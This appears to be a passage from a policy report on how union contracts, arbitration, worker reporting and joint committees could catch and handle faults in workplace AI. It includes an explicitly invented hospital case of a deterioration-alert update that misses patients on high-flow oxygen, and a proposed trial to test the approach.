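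Nurses at Mission Hospital in North Carolina may have won a veto over AI. Their 2024 contract prevents the hospital from using AI without the union's approval, according to the union's description in Healthcare Brew. The hospital did not comment. The veto's value would depend on whether it covers software updates. Epic already runs AI in the background of its medical records software, so a hospital could get a new AI feature through an update without buying anything.

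Hollywood screenwriters' 2023 contract, which followed a strike of almost five months, required studios to tell writers if any material they received from the studio came from AI. It also barred studios from requiring writers to use AI software, so each writer could refuse the tool without showing that it was dangerous. This works well for scripts because a writer who refuses AI puts nobody at risk, but a nurse who refused to look at any sepsis alerts might miss a patient who needed help.

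| Agreement | What workers get | Can they keep a system out? |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and the Alliance | A task force, team projects, and notice of AI that monitors staff | No |
| New York hospitals | Power to override, protection for raising concerns, and talks about job losses | No |
| Mission Hospital | Approval before the hospital uses AI, according to the union | Yes, if the union is right |
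| UC Davis Health | A discussion before the BioButton's introduction | No |
| Hollywood screenwriters (2023) | Freedom not to use AI, and disclosure of AI material | Only from their own writing |

### When arbitrators write the contract

Hospital workers in Ontario can't legally strike. If they and their employers can't agree on a contract, a board of arbitrators sets the terms, a process called interest arbitration. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) asked a board to require hospitals to give notice whenever they expected to use AI. The board refused on 17 August 2026, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The decision covers 14,000 staff at 57 hospitals.

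The board said the contract's existing clause on technological change was broad enough to include AI, and OPSEU can still use that statement in future grievances. But such clauses often apply only when technology displaces workers or substantially changes their jobs. If a hospital adds a sepsis alert and keeps all its nurses, it could argue that the clause doesn't require it to announce the alert.

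Interest arbitrators generally try to reproduce the agreement the two sides would have reached on their own, so they are reluctant to create new rights. OPSEU can't strike for an AI clause, and arbitrators may not award one until unions that can strike have made such clauses common.

OPSEU is still raising AI in almost all its negotiations. The Canadian Union of Public Employees, which has nearly 310,000 members in Ontario, wants to ban emotion recognition and decisions made entirely by AI. It advises local branches that no single AI clause can protect workers and that branches should build up protections over several contracts.

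### Whether unions make workplaces safer

Unions often claim that they make work safer, and evidence from American coal mines partly supports this. In *Coal Mine Safety: Do Unions Make a Difference?* (2013), the legal scholar Alison Morantz compared union and non-union underground mines from 1993 to 2010, adjusting for differences such as mine size. Unionisation was associated with about 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths, a wide range because deaths are rare.

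Union mines also recorded more injuries in total. Morantz attributes this to fuller reporting, since miners and managers can leave a sprained back unreported but can hardly hide an amputation or a death. Severe injuries therefore give a more reliable comparison. The stronger committees in Bangladesh may also have increased reporting.

Morantz could not assign unions to mines at random, so union mines may have been safer for reasons the data didn't capture. Earlier research had found no safety benefit from unions in the 1970s and 1980s. Miners also know the signs of a bad roof, but a union can't protect patients from a small statistical bias that none of its members can see.

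Research on nursing homes is closer to the problem of clinical AI, because it measures harm to the people workers serve. *Mortality Rates From COVID-19 Are Lower In Unionized Nursing Homes* (Dean, Venkataramani and Kimmel, 2020) compared 355 homes in New York State early in the pandemic. After adjusting for other differences, it found that the share of residents who died of COVID-19 was 1.29 percentage points lower in homes with a union, a relative difference of 30 per cent.

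Dean and other colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 with more than 13,000 homes across the country. Between June 2020 and March 2021, residents' death rates from COVID-19 were 10.8 per cent lower in unionised homes, and workers' infection rates were 6.8 per cent lower. The larger study found a much smaller difference, so the 30 per cent figure probably shouldn't be applied outside New York's first wave. Both studies are observational, and unionised homes may also have had better managers or more money.

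Protective equipment is a plausible explanation, since the unionised homes in New York had more of it. Masks protect both workers and residents, so a union that demands them for its members also helps residents. A union that demands fewer false alerts should likewise help patients, because false alerts waste both nurses' and patients' time. Unions are less likely to act against a biased score that harms patients but makes nobody's shift harder, because they have less reason to use their bargaining power on it, even if individual nurses care a great deal.

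### Safety claims and job protection

Employers may suspect that a union calls an AI system dangerous because it threatens jobs. The suspicion is reasonable, since unions exist partly to protect jobs, and OPSEU lists job losses among its main concerns about AI. A false safety claim can also hurt people. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI support than without it. If a union vetoed a similar system for a service that screened 100,000 women a year, screening could miss about 140 more cancers that year.

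Employers have a motive too, because replacing staff with a system saves them money. Both motives were present in Kaiser's camera pilot. A person who sits beside a confused patient could lose their job, but they can also catch the patient before a fall, which a camera can't do. Either side could be right, even though each would benefit from its own argument.

The hospital could settle much of this with a trial that randomly assigned 20 wards to keep their sitters and 20 to use cameras, then counted falls. If falls were much more common with cameras, the union's warning would be right, whatever its motive. If the trial were large enough and found no important difference, the union could still object, but it would have to argue openly about job losses.

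The remedy a union asks for is also evidence of its motive. Recording missed alerts or exempting dialysis patients from a protocol would protect hardly any jobs, so a union that asks for these probably cares about the fault. A request for a permanent ban on a tool that replaces staff is harder to interpret. A union with a veto could also withhold approval of a safe system until it got a pay rise. A pause that ends after independent testing would give it less opportunity to do this.

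A separate agreement on job security can also help. Kaiser and its partnership unions have long had one that protects workers from layoffs when technology changes. Kochan and colleagues think this is why the AI negotiators spent so little time on job security. Kaiser's Northern California therapists belong to a different union, which accused Kaiser of planning layoffs. Kaiser Permanente (2026) replied that it had never cut its mental health clinicians in the region and that its AI does not make care decisions. During a dispute over layoffs, Kaiser's managers may find it easy to dismiss a therapist's warning about a faulty tool.

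### Workers without a union

Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and the share is lower in private companies. Most warehouse staff and drivers directed by software have no contract that mentions AI. They can still use the laws on retaliation and dangerous work, but they have no arbitrator to go to, and their employers have no duty to negotiate with them.

A non-union employer could copy Kaiser's teams. Kochan and colleagues encourage this, but doubt that managers would listen to workers without collective power. The employer could also disband the teams whenever they became inconvenient.

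US law also limits what such teams may do. Since 1935 it has barred employers from controlling organisations that deal with them on employees' behalf over working conditions, because companies used to set up unions they controlled to keep out independent ones. A team that only gathers ideas or reports faults is usually legal. But an employer might break the law if it created a team, chose its members and had them negotiate with managers over the pace set by warehouse software.

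In November 2026 the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argued that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs, and that unions let them act on what they see. The institute wrote the brief as part of a series with the technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, so its support for unions is to be expected. The brief recommends the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, a bill that would make it easier to form a union and increase the penalties for employers who obstruct unions. The bill would do little for workers who still didn't have a union.

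Some other proposals would reach those workers directly. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* suggests that Congress clarify workers' right to bargain over AI, and consider sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement covers a whole industry. It also suggests boards made up of worker, employer and government representatives. A board for warehousing could require every company's software to allow pickers time to walk between items. No company could then gain an advantage by leaving out that time, and pickers would be covered whether or not they had a union.

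Illinois has begun to try sectoral bargaining for ride-hailing drivers. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, reported in August 2026 that Illinois had become the third state in two years to create such a system. Drivers are a good test of sectoral bargaining because an app can assign their trips and suspend their accounts, and they have no shared workplace where a union could easily recruit them.

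An industry-wide agreement would still need people inside each company to check that the employer obeyed it. A single software update can drop the walking time, and a board that meets in the state capital won't notice. The pickers might notice, but without a union or safety representative on site, one of them would have to report their own employer.

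## How the rights could be combined in one workplace

A nurse who overrides an AI alert protects only her own patient. A committee could protect later patients, but only if it hears from her and can see the software's records.

No workplace seems to have published results from combining these rights over AI, so the example here is invented. The evidence behind it comes mostly from hospital software, and much of that software produces simple alerts by following written rules rather than using AI.

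### A fault in an update

Suppose a hospital uses AI to predict which patients are about to deteriorate. The software shows a green, amber or red score beside each patient's name, and a red score triggers an alert. Nurses chart the breathing rates of patients on high-flow oxygen in a separate field, and an update stops the software from reading those rates. It treats the missing number as normal, so these patients' scores stay green while they get worse.

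Similar faults have occurred in simpler systems. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2018) describes an alert at a Boston hospital that reminded staff to monitor thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug. The alert stopped working after the drug's internal code changed in another system. The researchers also surveyed chief medical information officers, who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Only 29 took part, but 93 per cent of them had seen at least one such malfunction and two-thirds saw them every year, according to Miliard's *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says*.

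The hospital could handle the fault like this. The deadlines are suggestions.

| Step | Who decides | By when | If people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The nurse | At once | She can still call the emergency team, whose doctor decides on treatment |
| Report | The nurse files it and a clinical reviewer sorts it | End of the shift, then one working day | She can send it straight to the committee's worker members |
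| Review | A joint committee of workers and managers | Three working days | Either side can call in an outside expert |
| Suspension | One worker member and one manager together | The same day | The hospital hides the disputed scores until the expert decides, within two days |
| Notice to the developer and regulator | The manager responsible for the software | 24 hours after the suspension | Any committee member can send the notice |
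| Reply to the nurse | The clinical reviewer | Two weeks after the report | She can ask the committee to reopen the case |

### From the bedside to the committee

The nurse sees a patient on high-flow oxygen who is breathing fast and looks exhausted, but whose score is green. She calls the emergency team anyway. Under the hospital's rules, she never needs permission to give a patient more attention than the software recommends.

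Melissa Beebe, the nurse who questioned the BioButton, has described a stricter rule. According to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review, she was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because it did not account for her patient's leukaemia, but she needed a doctor's approval to override it. Requiring a second opinion is easier to justify when an override means withholding treatment, as it did in this case, provided that a doctor answers within minutes.

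After the emergency, the nurse clicks a button marked "the software seems wrong" and types "high-flow oxygen, breathing fast, still green". The system attaches the score, the data behind it and the software version. The button's wording matters because she might not think of the event as harm, since her patient got help in time. Fierce Healthcare reported that 46 per cent of the events missing from US hospitals' records were left out because staff didn't think of them as harm.

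Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, already does some of this. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) says that Duke added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports. Each AI tool has a named clinical owner and a named technical owner, and an AI specialist joins the review of any flagged event. The paper gives no results, and Economou works on Duke's AI programme. The paper also doesn't describe any role for elected worker representatives, who sit on the invented hospital's committee.

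Reports can lead to quick repairs if someone reads them. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes two US hospital groups that let staff comment on an alert by clicking a smiling, neutral or frowning face. At one, somebody accidentally released a test version of a drug warning, which then appeared for every adult patient. Complaints arrived through the feedback buttons within minutes, sooner than through the IT help desk. The team fixed the alert within four hours, after it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters.

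That fault was easy to notice because it produced far too many alerts. The invented fault produces too few, so the hospital should also record the score automatically whenever anyone calls the emergency team. The committee could then find patients whose scores were green at the time, even if nobody reported them.

When the reviewer sees a second report about high-flow oxygen, she calls the committee together. It compares the month before the update with the month after:

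| Patients who deteriorated | Flagged before the update | Flagged after the update |
|---|---|---|
| On high-flow oxygen | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Everyone else | 126 of 180 | 126 of 180 |
| Total | 140 of 200 (70 per cent) | 128 of 200 (64 per cent) |

Someone who saw only the overall six-point fall could reasonably attribute it to chance. The fall among high-flow patients is far too large to be chance. But the committee might not have looked at those patients separately without the nurse's report, and she couldn't have proved the fault from one patient.

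### Suspending the alert and telling others

One worker member and one manager can act together, as under Ontario's rule for dangerous work. They hide the scores of high-flow patients and have nurses check those patients every hour. Joyce and colleagues recommend preparing such a substitute routine before a tool goes into use, so nobody has to invent one during an emergency.

The hospital then goes back to the previous version, if the developer allows it. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends having a plan for this with every update and, where needed, retesting a suspended system before it returns to use. The hospital could test the corrected version in a "silent trial", which *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes as running a model on live data without showing staff its predictions.

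The developer needs to know because other hospitals may have installed the same update. Epic, for example, has 41.3 per cent of the inpatient market for electronic records, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Epic trains its deterioration model on data from a few hospitals and offers it to the rest.

Under the EU's AI Act, a hospital would have to report a serious incident to the developer first and then to the regulator. *The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes telling both at once. That seems better, because a developer has a commercial reason to treat a fault as one hospital's local problem. If the developer denies the fault, the hospital can keep the scores hidden until the software correctly flags the patients it had missed.

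The nurse's case might not count as a serious incident under the Act, because her patient recovered. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the Act's definition rests mainly on harm that has already happened. Developers have up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, and 10 if someone dies. Aviation and other high-risk fields routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely used system for doing so. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reports, added Adam Hart's near miss with the sepsis alert "a few years" after it happened, four days after a magazine published his story.

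Finally, the reviewer tells the nurse what the committee found and what to do until the software is fixed. If the score had been right, explaining why would help her judge the next one. Rubins and colleagues tried to reply to everyone who left written feedback through the faces. They say staff appreciated the replies, but they did not test whether replying led to more reports.

### The chance that somebody reports the fault

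A simple formula shows why the willingness to report matters so much. Suppose a nurse who meets the fault notices it with probability *p*, and reports what she notices with probability *r*. One encounter then produces a report with probability *pr*. If *n* encounters are independent of each other, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − *pr*)^*n*

Suppose *p* is 0.4 and *n* is 10. The chance of at least one report is about 34 per cent if nurses report a tenth of what they notice, and about 89 per cent if they report half. Protection from retaliation, a quick form and a useful reply could all raise *r*.

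A hospital that waits for several reports before acting needs *r* to be higher still. With the same numbers, the chance of at least three reports is about 32 per cent if nurses report half of what they notice, and less than 1 per cent if they report a tenth.

But nurses often have the same training and see the same screen, so they may all miss the same faults. Suppose they notice half of all faults 80 per cent of the time and never notice the other half. The average *p* is still 0.4, but with *r* at 0.5 the chance of a report in ten encounters is about 50 per cent instead of 89, and even a thousand encounters would not raise it above 50. Fear can have the same effect if one manager's reaction stops a whole ward from reporting.

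### Sorting out false reports

Nurses will also report some correct scores. Suppose the software produces 10,000 scores, of which 100 are wrong, and nurses report 40 per cent of the wrong scores and 2 per cent of the 9,900 correct ones. The hospital then receives 40 true reports and 198 false ones, so about one report in six is true.

Some alerts have a worse record. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model for a children's intensive care unit that detected almost twice as many critical events as the unit's existing tool, but only about 4 per cent of its individual alerts were correct.

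A quick first check would make the reports more useful. At ten minutes each, a reviewer could check all 238 reports in about 40 hours. If the reviewer kept nine in ten of the true reports and rejected eight in ten of the false ones, the committee would receive 36 true reports and about 40 false ones.

Pooling the reports can reveal a pattern before anyone checks them. Suppose 500 of the scores belong to high-flow patients, including 75 of the 100 wrong scores. Nurses would report nearly 8 per cent of the scores for high-flow patients, against about 2 per cent for other patients. As with overrides, the hospital needs a count of each group's scores to see this difference.

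Hospitals may already have useful reports that nobody reads. According to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*, researchers in Boston found five broken alerts by chance when a student was reading doctors' reasons for overriding them. A fuller search of the comments, described in *Cranky comments*, found malfunctions in 26 per cent of all active alert rules. The researchers suggest that even a hospital with little money could search the comments for irritable words and read the matches first.

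Pooling nurses' reports helps less when the nurses all make the same mistake. If a rumour spreads that the update is dangerous, they may all start reporting good scores as wrong. So the committee still has to check a sample of cases against what happened to the patients.

### What other kinds of monitoring see

| Source | What it sees best | Why it might miss the high-flow fault |
|---|---|---|
| Worker reports | Scores that clash with the patient in front of them | A nurse trusts the green score, or treats the patient and moves on |
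| Automated monitoring | Changes across every case, including missing data | Nobody set it to compare patients by type of oxygen |
| Outside audits | Small biases, and problems the employer would prefer to ignore | The update arrived after the audit |
| Complaints from patients and families | Delays, poor treatment and harm after discharge | They don't know that the score exists |

The best comparison between people and automated monitors comes from cloud computing. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 per cent in other cloud services. Automated monitors reported the rest. About 11 per cent of the monitors' reports were false alarms, compared with 6.6 per cent of people's reports. Nearly half of the AI services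 were still in development or preview, so their monitors may have improved since.

Hospitals also seem to rely on people to find errors. In *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, an Australian study, hospital software specialists said they struggled to find errors unless clinicians reported them. Only 58.1 per cent of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for declining performance, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*.

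Patients and families are often among the first to notice ordinary medical harm, but clinical AI is largely invisible to them, Joyce and colleagues note. A daughter might complain that nobody came when her father struggled to breathe, without knowing that the software's green score was part of the reason. Her complaint would still be useful if someone at the hospital checked what the software had shown.

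A hospital that could have only one of these should probably choose automated monitoring, because it covers every patient. Worker reports can still help somebody decide which groups the monitoring should compare. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that automatically collects results from certain AI tools at many organisations, which can reveal a trend sooner than any of them could find it alone.

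### Cost and delay

Reading reports takes skilled staff. One of Rubins's two hospital groups, Mass General Brigham, had a team of two doctors, four software coordinators and two data scientists. It received an average of about 315 override comments a day, many of which only explained a clinical decision. A small hospital couldn't pay for a team like that, but several could share one.

The steps need not delay urgent care, because the nurse acts first and the committee meets later. But testing each update silently does delay improvements. In the invented hospital, about ten high-flow patients deteriorate every two weeks. A two-week test would probably have revealed the fault, since the old version would have flagged about seven of them and the new one only about one. A two-week delay seems reasonable for a routine update. For an urgent correction, the committee could agree to a shorter test.

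### Harm from switching off a useful system

Suspending a system that works can hurt people. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied automated warnings on two British ward areas. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1 per cent) before the warnings began to 147 among 2,263 (6.5 per cent) afterwards. Something else may have changed at the same time, so the warnings may not account for the whole fall.

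In the invented hospital, turning off the whole system would be a mistake. Even after the faulty update, it correctly flags 128 patients a month. A week without it would lose about 30 warnings, roughly ten times the three or so lost to the fault each week, unless nurses' own checks made up the difference. Hiding only the high-flow scores would lose about one correct warning every two weeks, and nurses would no longer see a misleading green score.

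The choice is harder when nobody knows which patients the fault affects. The hospital could then keep the red alerts and hide the green scores. Staff would still get the software's warnings, but they could no longer take the absence of a warning as a sign that a patient was safe.

### When few workers are left to notice

The arrangement depends on nurses who see patients. If the hospital used AI to run the ward with fewer nurses, fewer people would be there to notice each fault. In the earlier illustration, with *r* at 0.5, cutting *n* from 10 to 3 lowers the chance of a report from 89 to 49 per cent. If the remaining nurses also lost some of their skill and *p* fell to 0.2, the chance would be 27 per cent.

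Radiology may face this problem soon. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers software that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals usually check quality by looking for disagreements between readers, but the software would be the only reader. The paper suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the software reports as normal.

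Suppose the software clears 1,000 X-rays a day and wrongly clears 1 per cent of them. If radiologists read a sample of 20 a day, there is about an 87 per cent chance that the sample will include at least one mistake within ten days. They would also have to recognise the mistake, so they would need enough other work to stay in practice. The hospital would have to keep paying for these checks, even though it bought the software partly to avoid them.

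*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could also file reports when they witness an incident involving another agent. It calls for filters, since agents might file many worthless reports. Agents' reports could help where no person is watching, but agents built on the same model may miss the same problems, so adding more of them could help little.

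### Proposals that link workers to regulators

The most detailed proposal is in *Worker Power and Voice in the AI Response* (2024), from Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy. Workers would elect an "AI impact monitor" wherever an employer uses AI to collect private information about them, track their performance or make decisions such as dismissals. The monitor would receive paid training, help colleagues report problems, and regularly send regulators anonymised totals of complaints and their outcomes. Regulators would have to publish this information and could use it to decide where to inspect or audit.

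Workers could elect a monitor without a union, and they could choose an outsider with technical skills. Committees of worker and employer representatives would also set minimum AI standards for each industry, which the monitors would help enforce. But the proposal is about software that manages or watches workers, so an alert for patient deterioration might not by itself entitle nurses to elect a monitor.

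*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports a reporting system open to the people who use AI as well as its developers. One example it draws on is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which NASA collects confidential reports on behalf of the US aviation regulator. A similar system for AI could keep a nurse's name from both her employer and the agency that might penalise the employer. The report also warns that processing submissions takes resources, which a regulator would have to weigh against the submissions' reliability.

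*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into layers. In its example of software that assesses job applicants, the people who watch individual cases report problems to others who look for patterns across groups, and both report to a compliance team. The compliance team also reports serious problems back to both. The invented hospital works much the same way, except that its workers help decide what happens next.

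Unions and their allies would probably want more than reporting. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026) describes a proposal from Cornell researchers for regular audits and shared oversight boards in home care, where many workers don't know that their employers use AI. TechEquity's *Take the Mic* (2025) argues that worker voice depends on technical training, protection from reprisals and enforceable law. The invented hospital could provide the training and protection itself, but only a law or a union contract could stop its managers from disbanding the committee.

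### How to test the design

A randomised trial could show whether the combination works. Suppose 40 hospitals use deterioration alerts from several developers, and all 40 receive the same automated monitoring. Researchers randomly pick 20 to add the committee, the reporting button and the powers described here. The other 20 add them a year later. Both groups need the monitoring because otherwise the trial might show only that spending money on AI safety helps.

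Comparing the same hospitals before and after would be cheaper, but *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* (Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues, 2016) warns that other events can badly distort such comparisons.

To measure the main outcome, auditors who don't know which hospitals have the committees would search the records of all 40 for faults. The number of reports would be a poor main outcome because a better system may encourage people to report more, as in Boudreau's factory trial.

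| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Days from the start of a fault until the hospital protects patients from it (main outcome) | The auditors' findings and the software's logs |
| Share of faults that staff reported | Comparison of reports with the auditors' findings |
| False reports and staff time | A checked sample of reports, and time records |
| Correct warnings lost during suspensions | A hidden copy of the software that keeps running |
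| Retaliation | Anonymous surveys, and records of shifts and discipline |
| Harm to patients | Cardiac arrests, unplanned transfers to intensive care, and deaths |

The patient outcomes resemble those in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the protocol for a randomised trial of an alert that uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping as a sign of their concern. The trial proposed here probably couldn't detect a difference in deaths, because most faults would affect few patients.

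The trial might detect a difference in how quickly hospitals deal with faults. If the auditors found 40 faults in each group, it would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 70 per cent in the share dealt with within 30 days. But this assumes that the faults are independent. If 20 hospitals install the same bad update, that counts as one fault, so the trial would need to include several developers and possibly more hospitals.

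The trial could also understate the benefit, because when a hospital with a committee reports a fault, the developer may fix it everywhere, including at hospitals without committees. The auditors should record who found each fault first and whether a hospital acted before the developer did. Researchers could add drills in which nurses at every hospital treat simulated patients whose green scores are misleading. Each hospital would face the same faults at no risk to real patients, although nurses may be more alert in a drill than on a night shift.
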